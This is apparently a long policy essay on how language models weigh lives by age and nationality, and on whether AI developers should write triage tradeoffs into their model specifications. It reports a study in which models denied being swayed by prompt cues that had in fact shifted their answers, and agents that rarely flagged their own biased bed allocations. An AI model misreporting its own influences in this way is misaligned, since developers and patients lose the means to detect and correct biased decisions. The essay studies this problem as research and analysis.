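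Blandfort and colleagues also asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of trials in conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue and reported that it had made no difference. Some of these denials may have been true. If a cue raises the share of answers for one group from 50% to 70%, most of those answers could have been the same without it. But the denials can't all be true, so a developer can't find out whether age affects its model's choices just by asking the model.

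Reasoning made the models less sensitive to emotional appeals and users' preferences, but much more sensitive to examples of earlier choices. This could matter in a hospital, where an agent that can see past decisions might pick up a rule about patients' ages from them, even if nobody meant those decisions as instructions.

The largest effect they highlight came from a sentence that resembles a specification. On a test of stereotypes about old people, DeepSeek's model without reasoning chose one answer 47% of the time. When the prompt added that "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor one group or the other, the share fell to 2% or rose to 95%, depending on the group. This was an extreme case, and the questions weren't about saving lives, but it shows how much a single line about good behavior can change a model's answers.

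### The gap in evidence on age

Results on age are scarce for models released in 2026. Blandfort and colleagues' study covers models from 2025 or earlier, and the 15-point average combines age with the four other comparisons. The study's main measure also combines all the group sizes, so it doesn't show how many old people a model would let die to save one young person.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses paired choices with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it ranks prominent people, companies and countries on questions such as whom the model trusts or whose growing influence it would welcome, so a country's rank doesn't measure how much the model values its citizens' lives. The dashboard also turns off the models' reasoning and excludes refusals from the scores, so if a model refused 95 of 100 comparisons, its ranking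 would be based on the other five.

### From answers to allocation

If exchange rates reflect something that guides behavior, they should predict how a model hands out a scarce resource. The evidence for this is indirect. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That shows the utilities carry over to a different kind of question, but the models were still answering questions rather than allocating a resource.

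*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values GPT-4o-mini states with the actions it selects, for 56 values in 12 countries. The values and actions mostly matched, with clear gaps for some values, such as independence and choosing one's own goals. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models blamed patients for unhealthy habits about as much as people did but usually allocated treatment at random.

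Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, came closer to real allocation by simulating a disaster in which GPT-4o-mini assigned scarce hospital beds. The patients came in pairs with the same condition and story but one differing attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. The two patients got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs when one model handled the whole decision and in 6.1% when nine agents divided the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

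These results are much milder than the exchange rates might suggest. The agents had medical information, which the forced-choice questions leave out. The twins also seem to have gone through the system as separate cases, so the model didn't have to choose between them. Even 6.9% may overstate the bias, because Arslan attributes every difference in how the model handled twins to the attribute that differed, but didn't include pairs of identical patients to show how often the model treats the same case differently by chance. The simulation also didn't vary age.

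The study showed that an agent is poor at checking its own decisions. A single model flagged fewer than 1% of its decisions when it reviewed them. Separate auditing agents did better when they had time to review everything, though they still missed 18.4% of the unequal outcomes. When they could review only one case at each step, they missed 43.8%, mainly because they saw only about two-thirds of the cases.

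None of these studies measured a model's exchange rate between two groups and then had the same model allocate a treatment between those groups. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether the rates matter.

### How far a model holds an unwritten tradeoff

GPT-4o's choices followed a pattern that OpenAI presumably didn't write, so in a weak sense a model can hold a life-value tradeoff that nobody gave it. But the term "exchange rate" suggests a stable preference that holds when something is at stake. A worker who accepts an extra $1,200 a year for a more dangerous job takes on a real risk and will probably want similar pay next year. GPT-4o risks nothing by answering "A", and its rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7 when the question became clearer.

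The ranking was more stable than the rate, at least for the three countries above, so it seems more accurate to say that GPT-4o favored some nationalities than that it valued one life as much as ten others. For age, it is uncertain even whether current models favor younger or older people.

Even a slight preference can determine who lives. A hospital's AI agent would probably read the same form for thousands of patients, so a preference that depends on wording would be stable in practice. If one hospital's form describes a patient as "elderly" and another's gives his age as 80, the two hospitals could end up with different age rules that nobody chose.

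### What a developer should measure

A developer could start by finding when its model switches from one group to the other. It could keep the three 30-year-olds in Plan B, who have 50 years left each, and increase the number of 80-year-olds on the other side, who have 8 years left each. A model that counts lives equally should switch to the older group when that group reaches four people. One that counts an older life as half a younger one should switch at seven, and one that counts life-years should switch at 19.

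The developer should also vary age and remaining years separately. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old would each live another ten years and the model still prefers the younger patient, it is using age itself or something associated with it. Without this comparison, the developer can't tell whether the model prefers younger patients because they have more years left or because it gives less weight to older people.

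The answer choices should include the options the model would have in actual use, such as holding a lottery, declining, or asking a doctor. The developer should count refusals instead of discarding them, and should test the model with the reasoning settings that customers will use, in several wordings, and with cues in both directions. Repeating the unchanged questions would show how much the answers vary by chance. Measuring a percentage to within about five points takes roughly 400 answers for each version of a question.

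The developer should test an agent on a real task in which the patient's age is one detail in a medical record. The test should include pairs of patients who differ only in age and pairs who are identical. If outcomes differ within the identical pairs almost as often as within the others, age probably has little effect.

Finally, the developer should check whether training can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the vote splits of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Those questions were also paired choices, so a developer would also need to repeat the agent test after training on a new rule.

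A rule that all lives count equally will barely change the model's behavior if the model already sends the treatment to the eight 80-year-olds under every wording. In that case, the developer is mainly deciding what to state in public. But if the model's choice changes with the wording, leaving the rule out lets whoever writes the hospital's form decide who gets the treatment.

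## Leaving the tradeoff out of the specification

A hospital's intake form can determine which patients an AI agent favors only if the agent's specification leaves that choice open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about fairness, harm and moral disagreement, but an agent could use either company's principles to justify giving a scarce treatment to either older or younger patients.

### What OpenAI has written

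OpenAI has come closest to a rule on whose life comes first in the "Uphold fairness" section of its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version). This is a root-level rule, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override. When the model helps someone make a decision, it shouldn't show preference based on "demographic details or protected traits", unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once from Mike and once from Maria, and the model should give both the same score.

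A patient's age affects how long a treatment will keep him alive, unlike a student's name, which has no bearing on a proof. OpenAI's example of a legitimate exception is an age restriction for a service. A hospital could argue that triage is another exception, and a patients' group could reply that favoring the young is what the rule forbids. The rule also covers only which facts about people to ignore, and leaves open whether saving eight people is better than saving three.

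On contested moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wanted the model to explain the main views without taking a stance. In its sample reply to a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model flips an imaginary coin. OpenAI made an exception for questions where it saw no real doubt. For example, the model should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. That question involves a tradeoff between very different stakes, but hardly anyone needs help answering it.

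The reorganized Model Spec of October 29, 2026 still doesn't seem to include a principle for weighing lives by age or number. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison with the August version in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, describes new principles on human oversight, memory and social norms, but none on this tradeoff. Mowshowitz, who also compared the texts, found the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

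Some of the new guidance would still affect an agent that distributes medicine. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" includes attending to the people a task affects and following the relevant social and professional norms. According to 日本時事新聞, when those norms allow several reasonable approaches, the model should briefly explain the important tradeoffs if the user would probably want to compare them. But medical norms differ from place to place. Utah agreed to stop using long-term life expectancy in triage, while England's drug agency gives extra weight to patients who stand to lose many healthy years. An agent that follows local norms could therefore choose differently in Utah and England.

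OpenAI deliberately leaves much of its models' style and personality unspecified so that users' preferences can decide them. This makes sense for tone, because the person who chooses a chatty model is the one who has to read it. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a hospital's preferences decide a life-value tradeoff, because the patients bear the result.

### What Anthropic has written

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including fairness and equality, individual wellbeing, and the safety of vulnerable groups. A separate list of considerations for judging harm includes how likely, severe, and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect.

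Anthropic therefore gives some weight to the number of people affected, which OpenAI's fairness rule does not. But Anthropic doesn't explain how to weigh that number against the severity of the harm, and the two can conflict. If the choice is between eight deaths at age 80 and three at age 30, the first option has more deaths, but each death at 30 takes away more of a life. Anthropic doesn't say whether that difference should matter.

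It does suggest that, because many people send Claude similar messages, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly be sending one and choose the response that works best as a policy. A triage agent that reasons this way would notice that it is setting a rule for thousands of patients, but it would still need some idea of what makes one rule better than another.

Other developers offer less to examine. Microsoft's draft will not guide its models until 2027, and companies that publish no detailed specification leave this and other questions open.

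### The case for unstated rationing

People defended leaving such rules unwritten long before AI specifications existed. In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separated two decisions about a scarce good: how much of it to provide, and who should get it. Both decisions can embarrass a society that calls life priceless, because it could usually have paid for more and it still has to deny the good to someone. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that societies look for methods that hide this conflict. Juries are one model, because jurors come from the public, decide one case at a time and give no reasons, so they never announce a general rule about whose life matters more.

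But people may not stay comfortable with such methods for long. In Seattle in the early 1960s, an anonymous committee of citizens chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis. In 1962 *Life* magazine described how the members considered patients' marriages, jobs and churchgoing. Two critics later remarked that Seattle was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Congress largely ended the problem in 1972 by extending Medicare to most people who needed dialysis, a solution that isn't available to an AI developer.

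The sociologist David Mechanic made a more practical case in the *BMJ* in 1995. He thought that explicit rationing concentrates conflict and is politically unstable, because every published exclusion gives opponents something specific to attack. Doctors working within a budget can also respond to things a rule would miss, such as how much a patient wants an operation or whether anyone is at home to look after her. Mechanic accepted that doctors should use guidelines and research on outcomes, but he wanted them to keep substantial discretion. The fate of the EPA's senior discount, the one number in its analysis simple enough to fit on a sticker, supports his claim that explicit rationing is politically unstable.

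In 1997 the *BMJ* published a debate on whether the British health service should ration explicitly. The health economist Joanna Coast, arguing against, pointed out that openness can cause distress. Suppose a surgeon tells an 80-year-old man that an operation isn't suitable for him. He may accept this as bad luck. If he learns instead that the operation would help but the service has decided not to pay for it, he is just as ill and also has a grievance. Coast added that citizens can suffer too, if the service asks them to help decide whom to turn away. An economist who counts only the health each system produces will miss both harms.

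Len Doyal, a medical ethicist, countered that patients have a right to know why a public service refuses them treatment, and that without stated principles nobody can check whether doctors treat people with equal needs equally. The Seattle committee is a good example of this problem. Its members probably thought they were using sensible judgment, and only publicity revealed that they had been favoring patients who led conventional lives.

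Coast is right that the distress is real, and a policy that ignores it is incomplete. But the man in the example is calmer only because he misunderstands why he was refused, and an AI model is poorly suited to preserving that misunderstanding. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid even white lies. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its model, by default, not to withhold information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth. If the man asks the hospital's AI agent whether his age counted against him, the agent can decline to discuss it, but it can't give him a false, comforting answer without breaking its developer's rules on honesty.

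Leaving the tradeoff out of the specification can still spare people some distress. Most patients will never read OpenAI's Model Spec, and a public argument about the value of old people could hurt millions who will never need a scarce treatment. This is a reason for developers to write tactfully about age, but a much weaker reason to have no policy.

### Judgment and rules

A developer may also leave out a rule because it expects the model to do better without one. OpenAI says it wants its models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and Anthropic wrote most of its constitution in the hope that its models would do the same.

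Triage cases support this view. Suppose a developer tells a model to save the most life-years, and the model has only enough supplies to treat either eight 80-year-olds or three 30-year-olds. The rule favors the younger group. Then the model learns that another shipment will arrive on Thursday and that only the younger patients can survive until then. It can now save all eleven by treating the older group first. A model that simply applied the rule to today's stock would miss this option, but one with good judgment would see it.

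This example shows that a rule needs exceptions, but not that judgment can replace the rule. Even when every patient's prospects are clear and no shipment is coming, the agent still has to decide whether saving more lives matters more than saving more years of life.

OpenAI's explanation of why its 2025 Spec included so many default instructions is a good argument against relying on judgment alone. The model could in theory work out many of the answers from broader principles, but OpenAI wrote that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes the model "less predictable for people". OpenAI had in mind choices such as whether to explain a piece of code or simply supply it. Predictability surely matters more to a hospital that has to tell families how it chooses than it does in such cases.

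Rules for a model are also easier to change than rules for a profession. OpenAI has published eight versions of its Spec since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞. A rule that turned out badly could be removed within months, although retraining the model might take longer than editing the text. The correction would not help patients who had already died.

Mechanic's case for discretion also depends on having many doctors. If a thousand doctors decide for themselves, some will favor younger patients and others older ones, and a patient who dislikes one doctor's answer may get a different one from another. Copies of one model will tend to favor the same patients, so the model's judgment works more like a national rule that nobody has debated.

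OpenAI warns, in a passage of the October Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they really want or what "future society should choose". Societies still disagree about how to rank patients by age. A model that settles the question alone, without instructions from anyone, comes close to what OpenAI is warning against.

### What happens where specifications are unclear

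In the 2025 paper *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how models behave in these gaps. They had a model write scenarios in which two values from a list of 3,307 conflict, so that no answer could fully satisfy both. Some scenarios were neutral and others leaned toward one value. They gave the resulting scenarios, more than 300,000 in all, to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

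They then scored how strongly each response favored each value, from 0 to 6, and found more than 70,000 scenarios where the models' scores were far apart. That alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with a specification, because the twelve models come from four companies with different aims, and a customer might want them to differ.

The more revealing test used five OpenAI models, which are all supposed to follow the same document. In scenarios where the twelve models disagreed most, all five broke OpenAI's Spec together 5 to 13 times as often. One model may break a rule because its training failed, but when all five do, the rule itself may be at fault, perhaps because it contradicts another or doesn't fit the case. Zhang and colleagues read through the scenarios and found examples of both problems. But these scenarios may also have been harder, so we can't tell from this figure how many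 violations a clearer text would prevent.

Three strong models acted as graders and judged whether responses complied with the Spec. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agree 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from graders interpreting the same passage differently.

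This matters because developers use model graders in training as well as in testing. Suppose the training questions are about scarce treatments and the specification doesn't mention age. One grader may reward answers that save the most people, and another may reward answers that save the most years of life. The model then learns some mixture of the two, or whichever approach the developer's chosen grader rewards. Either way, training still teaches the model how to treat age, but the developer no longer knows what it teaches.

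The test covered conflicts between values of every kind, so it doesn't show how often models differ over whose life to save. It also used 2025 models and earlier versions of the specifications. But the choice between Plans A and B is the kind of conflict it was designed to find, because a legitimate principle supports each plan and no choice satisfies both principles.

### Policies that work only in secret

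Some philosophers have gone further than Mechanic and Coast and argued that some policies can be right only as long as nobody announces them. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may sometimes be right to do, and privately recommend, "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He thought this followed from judging acts by their consequences. Announcing a policy is a separate act from carrying it out and has its own consequences. He also concluded that this view should itself be kept fairly quiet.

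Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Henry Sidgwick in a 2010 article, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They consider a surgeon who could let one patient die and use his organs to save several others, with no chance of anyone finding out. If people knew that surgeons did this, they would stop going to hospital, and far more would die. That is an excellent reason to condemn the practice in public but not a reason against a single act that stays secret, and they accept that such an act could be right. They also think such cases are rare, and that openness usually has better results.

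A developer could use the same reasoning about age. Suppose its staff are convinced that life-years are what matter. Each time an agent chooses Plan B over Plan A, it saves 86 more life-years. If they announce a rule that counts life-years, there may be protests, hospitals may drop the model, and the company may retreat to a rule that saves fewer years. So they train the model to count life-years and publish a specification that doesn't mention the rule.

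Bernard Williams called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. An enlightened few know the real reasons for a policy, and everyone else lives under it. He objected to the relationship this creates between the two groups, whether or not the few had calculated correctly. John Rawls made a similar point in *A Theory of Justice*. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they knew that everyone would know them, which rules out any principle that works only when hidden.

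Lazari-Radek and Singer fairly reply that Rawls assumes publicity instead of proving that right acts need it. This may succeed as an argument about what makes an act right. But Rawls's subject is the rules people live under together, and a company that sells a product to hospitals in dozens of countries is much closer to setting such rules than to making a surgeon's single decision. The older patients would lose out under a rule they had never heard of and couldn't challenge, whereas people who objected to the senior discount in 2003 could at least go to a hearing.

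Sidgwick's argument also requires the tradeoff to stay secret, and a developer is poorly placed to keep it secret. As the researchers who calculated exchange rates have shown, anyone with access to a model can give it the same patient 400 times in an afternoon, changing only the age, which nobody could have done with a 1990s surgeon. Employees can also leak training instructions. A reporter discovered the EPA's unannounced cut to its value of a statistical life by comparing old documents, which took more effort than testing a model does.

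Outside tests have limits, because an agent inside a hospital may have instructions and records that no outsider sees, and results from artificial questions can change with the wording. These limits do little to help a developer that wants to avoid controversy, because outsiders will still publish rates that may be exaggerated. If OpenAI had published a sentence on whose lives count equally, it could have called GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities a fault in the model when newspapers and podcasts discussed it. Without that sentence, readers could suspect that the company had intended the ranking.

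### Delegation and concealment

Two companies could publish identical specifications that don't mention age, with one delegating a decision and the other concealing one. The first might have tested its model, found no consistent preference between younger and older patients, and decided that hospitals should set their own rules. The second might have found that its model gives an 80-year-old's life a tenth of the weight of a 30-year-old's, and sold it to hospitals without telling them.

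What a company knows about its model and what it trains the model to do therefore matter more than the specification's wording. If its graders have an unpublished instruction to prefer answers that save more life-years, the company has an age policy. The same is true if it found a strong preference by accident and chose to keep it. A company that has never measured its model's preferences is harder to judge. It may not have thought of the question, which is forgivable in a small company whose model writes advertisements but less so in one that markets its model to hospitals. Failing to measure is worse still if the company's lawyers advised against looking.

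OpenAI said in 2025 that its public Spec might not include every detail of its policies, but was "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". It also listed non-public policies among the things a model may keep confidential. According to 日本時事新聞, the October 2026 version still allows for unpublished details. OpenAI has good reasons to leave some details out, since a detailed policy on biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But a reader who finds nothing about age in the Spec can't conclude that OpenAI has no policy on it.

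However, OpenAI also promises transparency, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, about the important rules behind its models' behavior and the reasons for them. A rule that gave some lives less weight would surely be important, so leaving it unpublished would break the promise, at least in those products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, so the promise may not cover a hospital's agent.

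To delegate the tradeoff honestly, the developer has to tell somebody that it is doing so. It could tell hospitals that the model has no built-in rule for choosing between patients, that tests found a certain pattern in its choices, and that they need to supply their own rule. This keeps the tradeoff out of the specification, but it gives up most of what Coast and Mechanic wanted from leaving the rule unstated, because the hospital now has to write it down.

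### Plans A and B under a silent specification

Suppose a hospital tells its agent only to make good use of the treatment. Plan A would save eight people and 64 life-years, and Plan B three people and 150 life-years. The agent can find support for either plan in principles that OpenAI and Anthropic have published:

| Principle | Interpretation that favors Plan A | Interpretation that favors Plan B |
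|---|---|---|
| Ignore demographic details | Disregard age and everything that depends on it, then save more people | Disregard age itself, but count years left as a medical fact |
| Minimize harm | Eight deaths are worse than three | Losing 150 years of life is worse than losing 64 |
| Consider how many people are affected and how severely | Number decides, since every death is equally severe | Severity decides, since the young lose more |
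| Follow professional norms | Local triage rules exclude long-term life expectancy | Local rules give weight to years gained |

If an administrator is on duty, the agent's best course under OpenAI's October guidance is probably to describe the tradeoff and ask her to decide. She may be reluctant and may not have expected to make the choice, but she will know it exists, and the patients' families can question her about it.

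At three in the morning nobody may answer the agent, and the treatment may expire before the day shift. The agent then has to rely on whatever tendencies it learned in training. Over 100 hospitals with the same two groups of patients, the model in the earlier example, which chooses Plan A 61% of the time, would send the treatment to the older group in 61 and to the younger group in 39. On average it would save 6.05 people and 97.5 life-years per hospital, which is fewer people than the 8 saved by always choosing Plan A and fewer life-years than the 150 saved by always choosing Plan B.

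A deliberate lottery with the same odds would produce the same averages, and some people would defend it as fair because it gives everyone a chance. But the agent isn't drawing lots, and its choices may depend on the wording of each hospital's form. If they do, the patients at a given hospital never had the chance that the average suggests.

A hospital can fill the gap by instructing the agent to put younger patients first or to ignore age. But under OpenAI's fairness rule, as written in 2025, the hospital wouldn't know how the agent would respond until the first patients needed treatment. The fairness rule was root-level, so a hospital's instruction couldn't override it, and the agent might refuse to apply an age rule that a health ministry had approved. Or the agent might decide that the context required the age rule and apply it, even in a country where doing so is illegal.

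## Writing the tradeoff into the specification

A hospital could predict how its agent would treat an 80-year-old if the developer published a rule for choosing between patients. Such a rule can take several forms, which differ in how much they decide in advance, how easily outsiders can check them and how much anger they are likely to cause.

### Four ways to write the rule

The sentences in this table are invented examples. Plan A saves eight 80-year-olds with 8 years left each, and Plan B saves three 30-year-olds with 50 years left each.

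| Form | Illustrative sentence | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "When treatment is scarce, count saving a person over 70 as half of saving a younger adult." | A, by 4 to 3 |
| Ordering | "When treatment is scarce, treat younger patients before older ones." | B |
| Principle | "Count every life equally, whatever the person's age, and save more lives rather than fewer." | A, by 8 to 3 |
| Procedure | "Follow the lawful rule of the institution you work for, and tell the people it affects what that rule is." | Depends on the hospital |

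The numerical rule is the most exact option. A hospital can work out in advance that the agent would choose the younger group over five older patients, and that six would produce a tie. But the rule also halves the weight of a person's life after age 70, and the developer would have to defend that cutoff.

The ordering contains no exchange rate, so an agent that followed it would save three 30-year-olds rather than eight 80-year-olds, or even eight hundred. Few people want that, so an ordering is easier to defend as a tie-breaker. If the agent saved the larger group and considered age only when the groups were equal in size, it would choose Plan A.

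The second half of the principle matters most, because an agent could count every life equally by flipping a coin between the plans. That would give all eleven patients the same chance of being saved, but it would save 5.5 people on average instead of eight.

The procedure leaves the decision to the hospital. A hospital that considers only short-term survival and the number of patients gets Plan A, and one that counts life-years gets Plan B. The developer still has to write a fallback for hospitals that have no rule, and a limit on which rules are acceptable, because a lawful rule can be indefensible, for instance if a country lets hospitals turn away patients of one religion. That limit would itself be a principle, so a workable specification would probably combine a procedure with a principle.

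### What outsiders can do with a published rule

A written rule gives critics an agency's own standard to cite, even when it doesn't stop the agency from changing course. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends a single value of a statistical life (VSL), $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, for every analysis that quantifies the benefit of fewer deaths. Thirteen months later, the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* could then argue that the agency had abandoned its own guidelines.

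The EPA's air office quietly cut its VSL between 2004 and 2008. The agency never sent the lower figure to outside experts for review or changed its official guidance to match, so anyone who compared the office's analyses with the guidance could see the difference.

A published rule would make a model's drift visible in the same way. Suppose a developer has publicly promised to count lives equally, but the next version of its model saves three 30-year-olds rather than five 80-year-olds. Outsiders can report this as a fault, whereas without the published promise the company could say that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI makes this argument for its whole Spec, which it says helps people tell whether a behavior "is a bug or a feature".

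The public also needs something specific to argue about. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the limits should be. It says that good text should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them", and that its staff often reached consensus once they had written a tradeoff down precisely. By that standard, the lack of a rule on whose life comes first is a gap.

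In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium asks developers to decide what their models should value, publish it, and try to meet their own standard. He doubts that most companies would endorse the exchange rates he found between races. If he is right, they could disown those rates with little backlash, because almost everyone agrees that race shouldn't affect the value of a life. Whether age should affect it is a harder question, because a company that commits to either answer will disappoint many reasonable people.

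### Which form belongs in a specification

*What should go in a model spec?*, from the research group Forethought, offers a checklist for deciding whether to include a rule. It sorts the possible reasons under four headings: whether the behavior is useful, whether outsiders can hold the company to it, whether publishing it helps society agree on a standard, and whether a model can learn it without bad side effects. It doesn't say how much weight to give each.

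Forethought considers rules more useful when they have a clear scope and people can understand them without special knowledge. The number, the ordering and the principle can all meet this test. The procedure is easy to understand, but a patient can't learn anything about his own chances from it without also seeing the hospital's rule.

Forethought suggests judging accountability by asking whether two readers of the text would agree on which behavior complies with it. They would nearly always agree on which behavior complies with the number. A published rule can also protect whistleblowers. If a company promises to count lives equally while its graders secretly reward life-years, an employee who exposes this can point to the broken promise.

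The principle does best on coordination. Forethought looks for standards that people with different worldviews could accept and that many groups would later defend, so that removing one would cause an outcry. "Every life counts equally" has a good chance of becoming such a standard. A weight of 0.5 is less likely to become one, because it is no easier to defend than 0.3, which would give the treatment to the younger group instead.

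Forethought also warns against rules that a model can't carry out, which it calls fake guardrails. The procedure could become one, because an agent that only reads records and dispatches drugs can't tell patients which rule it applied. The hospital would have to tell them.

The principle does better on most of these tests, but they measure how well a rule suits a public document. A simple and popular rule can still be wrong, and the fact that equality is easier to check won't persuade someone who thinks that years of life matter most.

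### Whether a company can ration legitimately

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known account of how to ration fairly when people disagree about what is fair. Daniels had come to think that theories of justice are too general to settle real disputes over treatment, so he asked what would lead the people who lose out to accept the decision-maker's authority. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares accepting such a decision to accepting the verdict of a fair trial, which we can see as legitimate even if we think it is mistaken.

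*Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) sets out the four conditions of the framework, which is called accountability for reasonableness. The decision-maker must publish its reasons. Fair-minded people must be able to recognize those reasons as relevant. Those affected must have a way to challenge the decision and get it revised. And some form of regulation must ensure that all of this happens. As *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* explains, Daniels and Sabin developed the conditions for managed care, in which American health plans control what treatment their members get. A private company can therefore meet them in principle.

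An AI developer can meet the publicity condition by publishing its reasons along with its rule. Anthropic explains its reasons at length, but Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution also refers to more specific guidelines, including some on medical advice, and says very little about their content or sources. Readers can't tell whether those guidelines include a rule about patients' ages.

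The relevance condition limits which reasons count. An older patient's family could recognize "more people will survive" as a relevant reason even if they disagreed with the rule, but not "hospitals prefer to buy a model that works this way."

Developers do worse on appeals. OpenAI says it has changed its Spec many times because of public feedback, so people can challenge the text. But a son who thinks the agent misread his father's record needs someone who can change the decision before the treatment is gone, and only the hospital can provide that person.

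A comparison with Britain suggests that regulation is the hardest condition to meet. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let ministers set the cost-effectiveness threshold that NICE, England's drug agency, uses. NICE would no longer have to consult the public on changes to its methods that follow from a minister's direction. This weakens one safeguard, but the government had to consult on the plan and amend the regulations, and ministers answer to Parliament. A developer could change the weight its model gives to old people's lives without doing any of this.

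The procedure has the best chance of meeting all four conditions, because a hospital can hear appeals and already has regulators. But it relies on the hospital to meet those conditions, and some hospitals won't.

### Objections to an open rule

The most practical objection to publishing a careful rule is that a backlash could force the developer to replace it with a cruder, worse one. After the protests of 2003, the EPA backed down, and Congress went further, using an amendment to a 2004 spending bill to bar the agency from adjusting the value of a life for age.

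How much this matters depends on what the developer would get by staying silent. Suppose it cares only about life-years. Under the silent specification in the earlier example, the model split its choices between the plans and saved an average of 97.5 life-years per hospital. A published rule that counts life-years would save 150 if it lasted, and 64 if protests forced the company to count lives equally. Publishing saves more life-years on average if the rule has more than a 39% chance of lasting. If the company would instead retreat to an agent that lets the treatment expire, that chance must exceed 65%. The figures come from an invented example, but they show that publishing can be the better choice even when a backlash is likely.

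Leaving the rule out doesn't avoid the problem others raise, that a company would be imposing its own view on the whole world. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the people who rate a model's answers during training may shape how it treats people quite unlike themselves, especially when a company uses one model in many countries. A written rule at least lets people elsewhere see whose view they are getting.

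Mor and colleagues would base the text on international human rights, which many countries already accept, and they regret that Anthropic's new constitution never uses the term. This would help with race or religion, but probably not with age, because people who agree that everyone has an equal right to life still disagree about whether to count years of life. The way laws are made answers the objection more directly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that legal rules represent a society's best attempt to resolve its disagreements, and that democracies at least aim to make them in the open. But the law may not provide a rule. In Germany, a court struck down the federal triage law in 2025 and left the matter to the states.

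People may also use a number for purposes it wasn't meant for. The EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether they chose it and can control it, and cautions that using a value from one kind of risk for another may bias the result. Most VSL estimates are based on dangerous jobs, which people choose more freely than they choose polluted air. Numbers also stay in use after their evidence is dated. In *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011), the EPA's outside Science Advisory Board complained that the agency's estimates came from studies at least 20 years old. The agency's 2024 guidance still relies on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991.

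An AI agent could misuse a number more quickly than an agency could. A weight of 0.5 that the developer meant for scarce drugs might also affect which crisis-line callers the agent answers first, or whether it treats a care home's complaint about its fire alarms as urgent. The developer can limit the rule's scope, as the words "when treatment is scarce" do in the illustration, and set a date to review it. Neither helps if the model learns something broader than the written rule.

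The objection about training rests on that possibility. Forethought quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that training Claude on even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about people's needs. Forethought also describes a related theory, the persona selection model, in which training a model to do something makes it more like the kind of person who would do it. A model trained to count older patients half as much as younger ones might become more like someone who thinks old people matter less, and then give an 80-year-old careless advice about chest pain.

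This worry is reasonable, but for rules about lives it is still a prediction. Forethought suggests asking what happens if training only partly succeeds. A model that slightly misunderstands "count every life equally" will probably still behave decently, while one that slightly misunderstands "treat younger patients first" might neglect the old in general. The procedure could also produce a model that carries out whatever an institution tells it to do. A developer can reduce these risks by training the model on the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself, and by checking whether its ordinary medical advice to older people gets worse.

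Mor and colleagues give another reason to be wary of precise text. They found that Meta's hate speech policies had become more detailed over a decade, while the language models that enforce such policies apply them flexibly, more like broad standards. A published weight of 0.5 could similarly lead hospitals to expect the agent to follow it more exactly than it will.

### Changing the name

Economists have long hoped that a better name for the "value of a statistical life" would reduce public anger. In *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* (2010), Cameron proposed referring instead to people's willingness to swap other goods and services for a "microrisk reduction" in the chance of sudden death. That December, the EPA suggested "value of mortality risk". Its Science Advisory Board enthusiastically supported a change, but preferred "value of risk reduction" and advised the agency to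 test the wording on the public. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, was skeptical and titled its response *EPA to Re-Brand Mortality Risk Reduction*.

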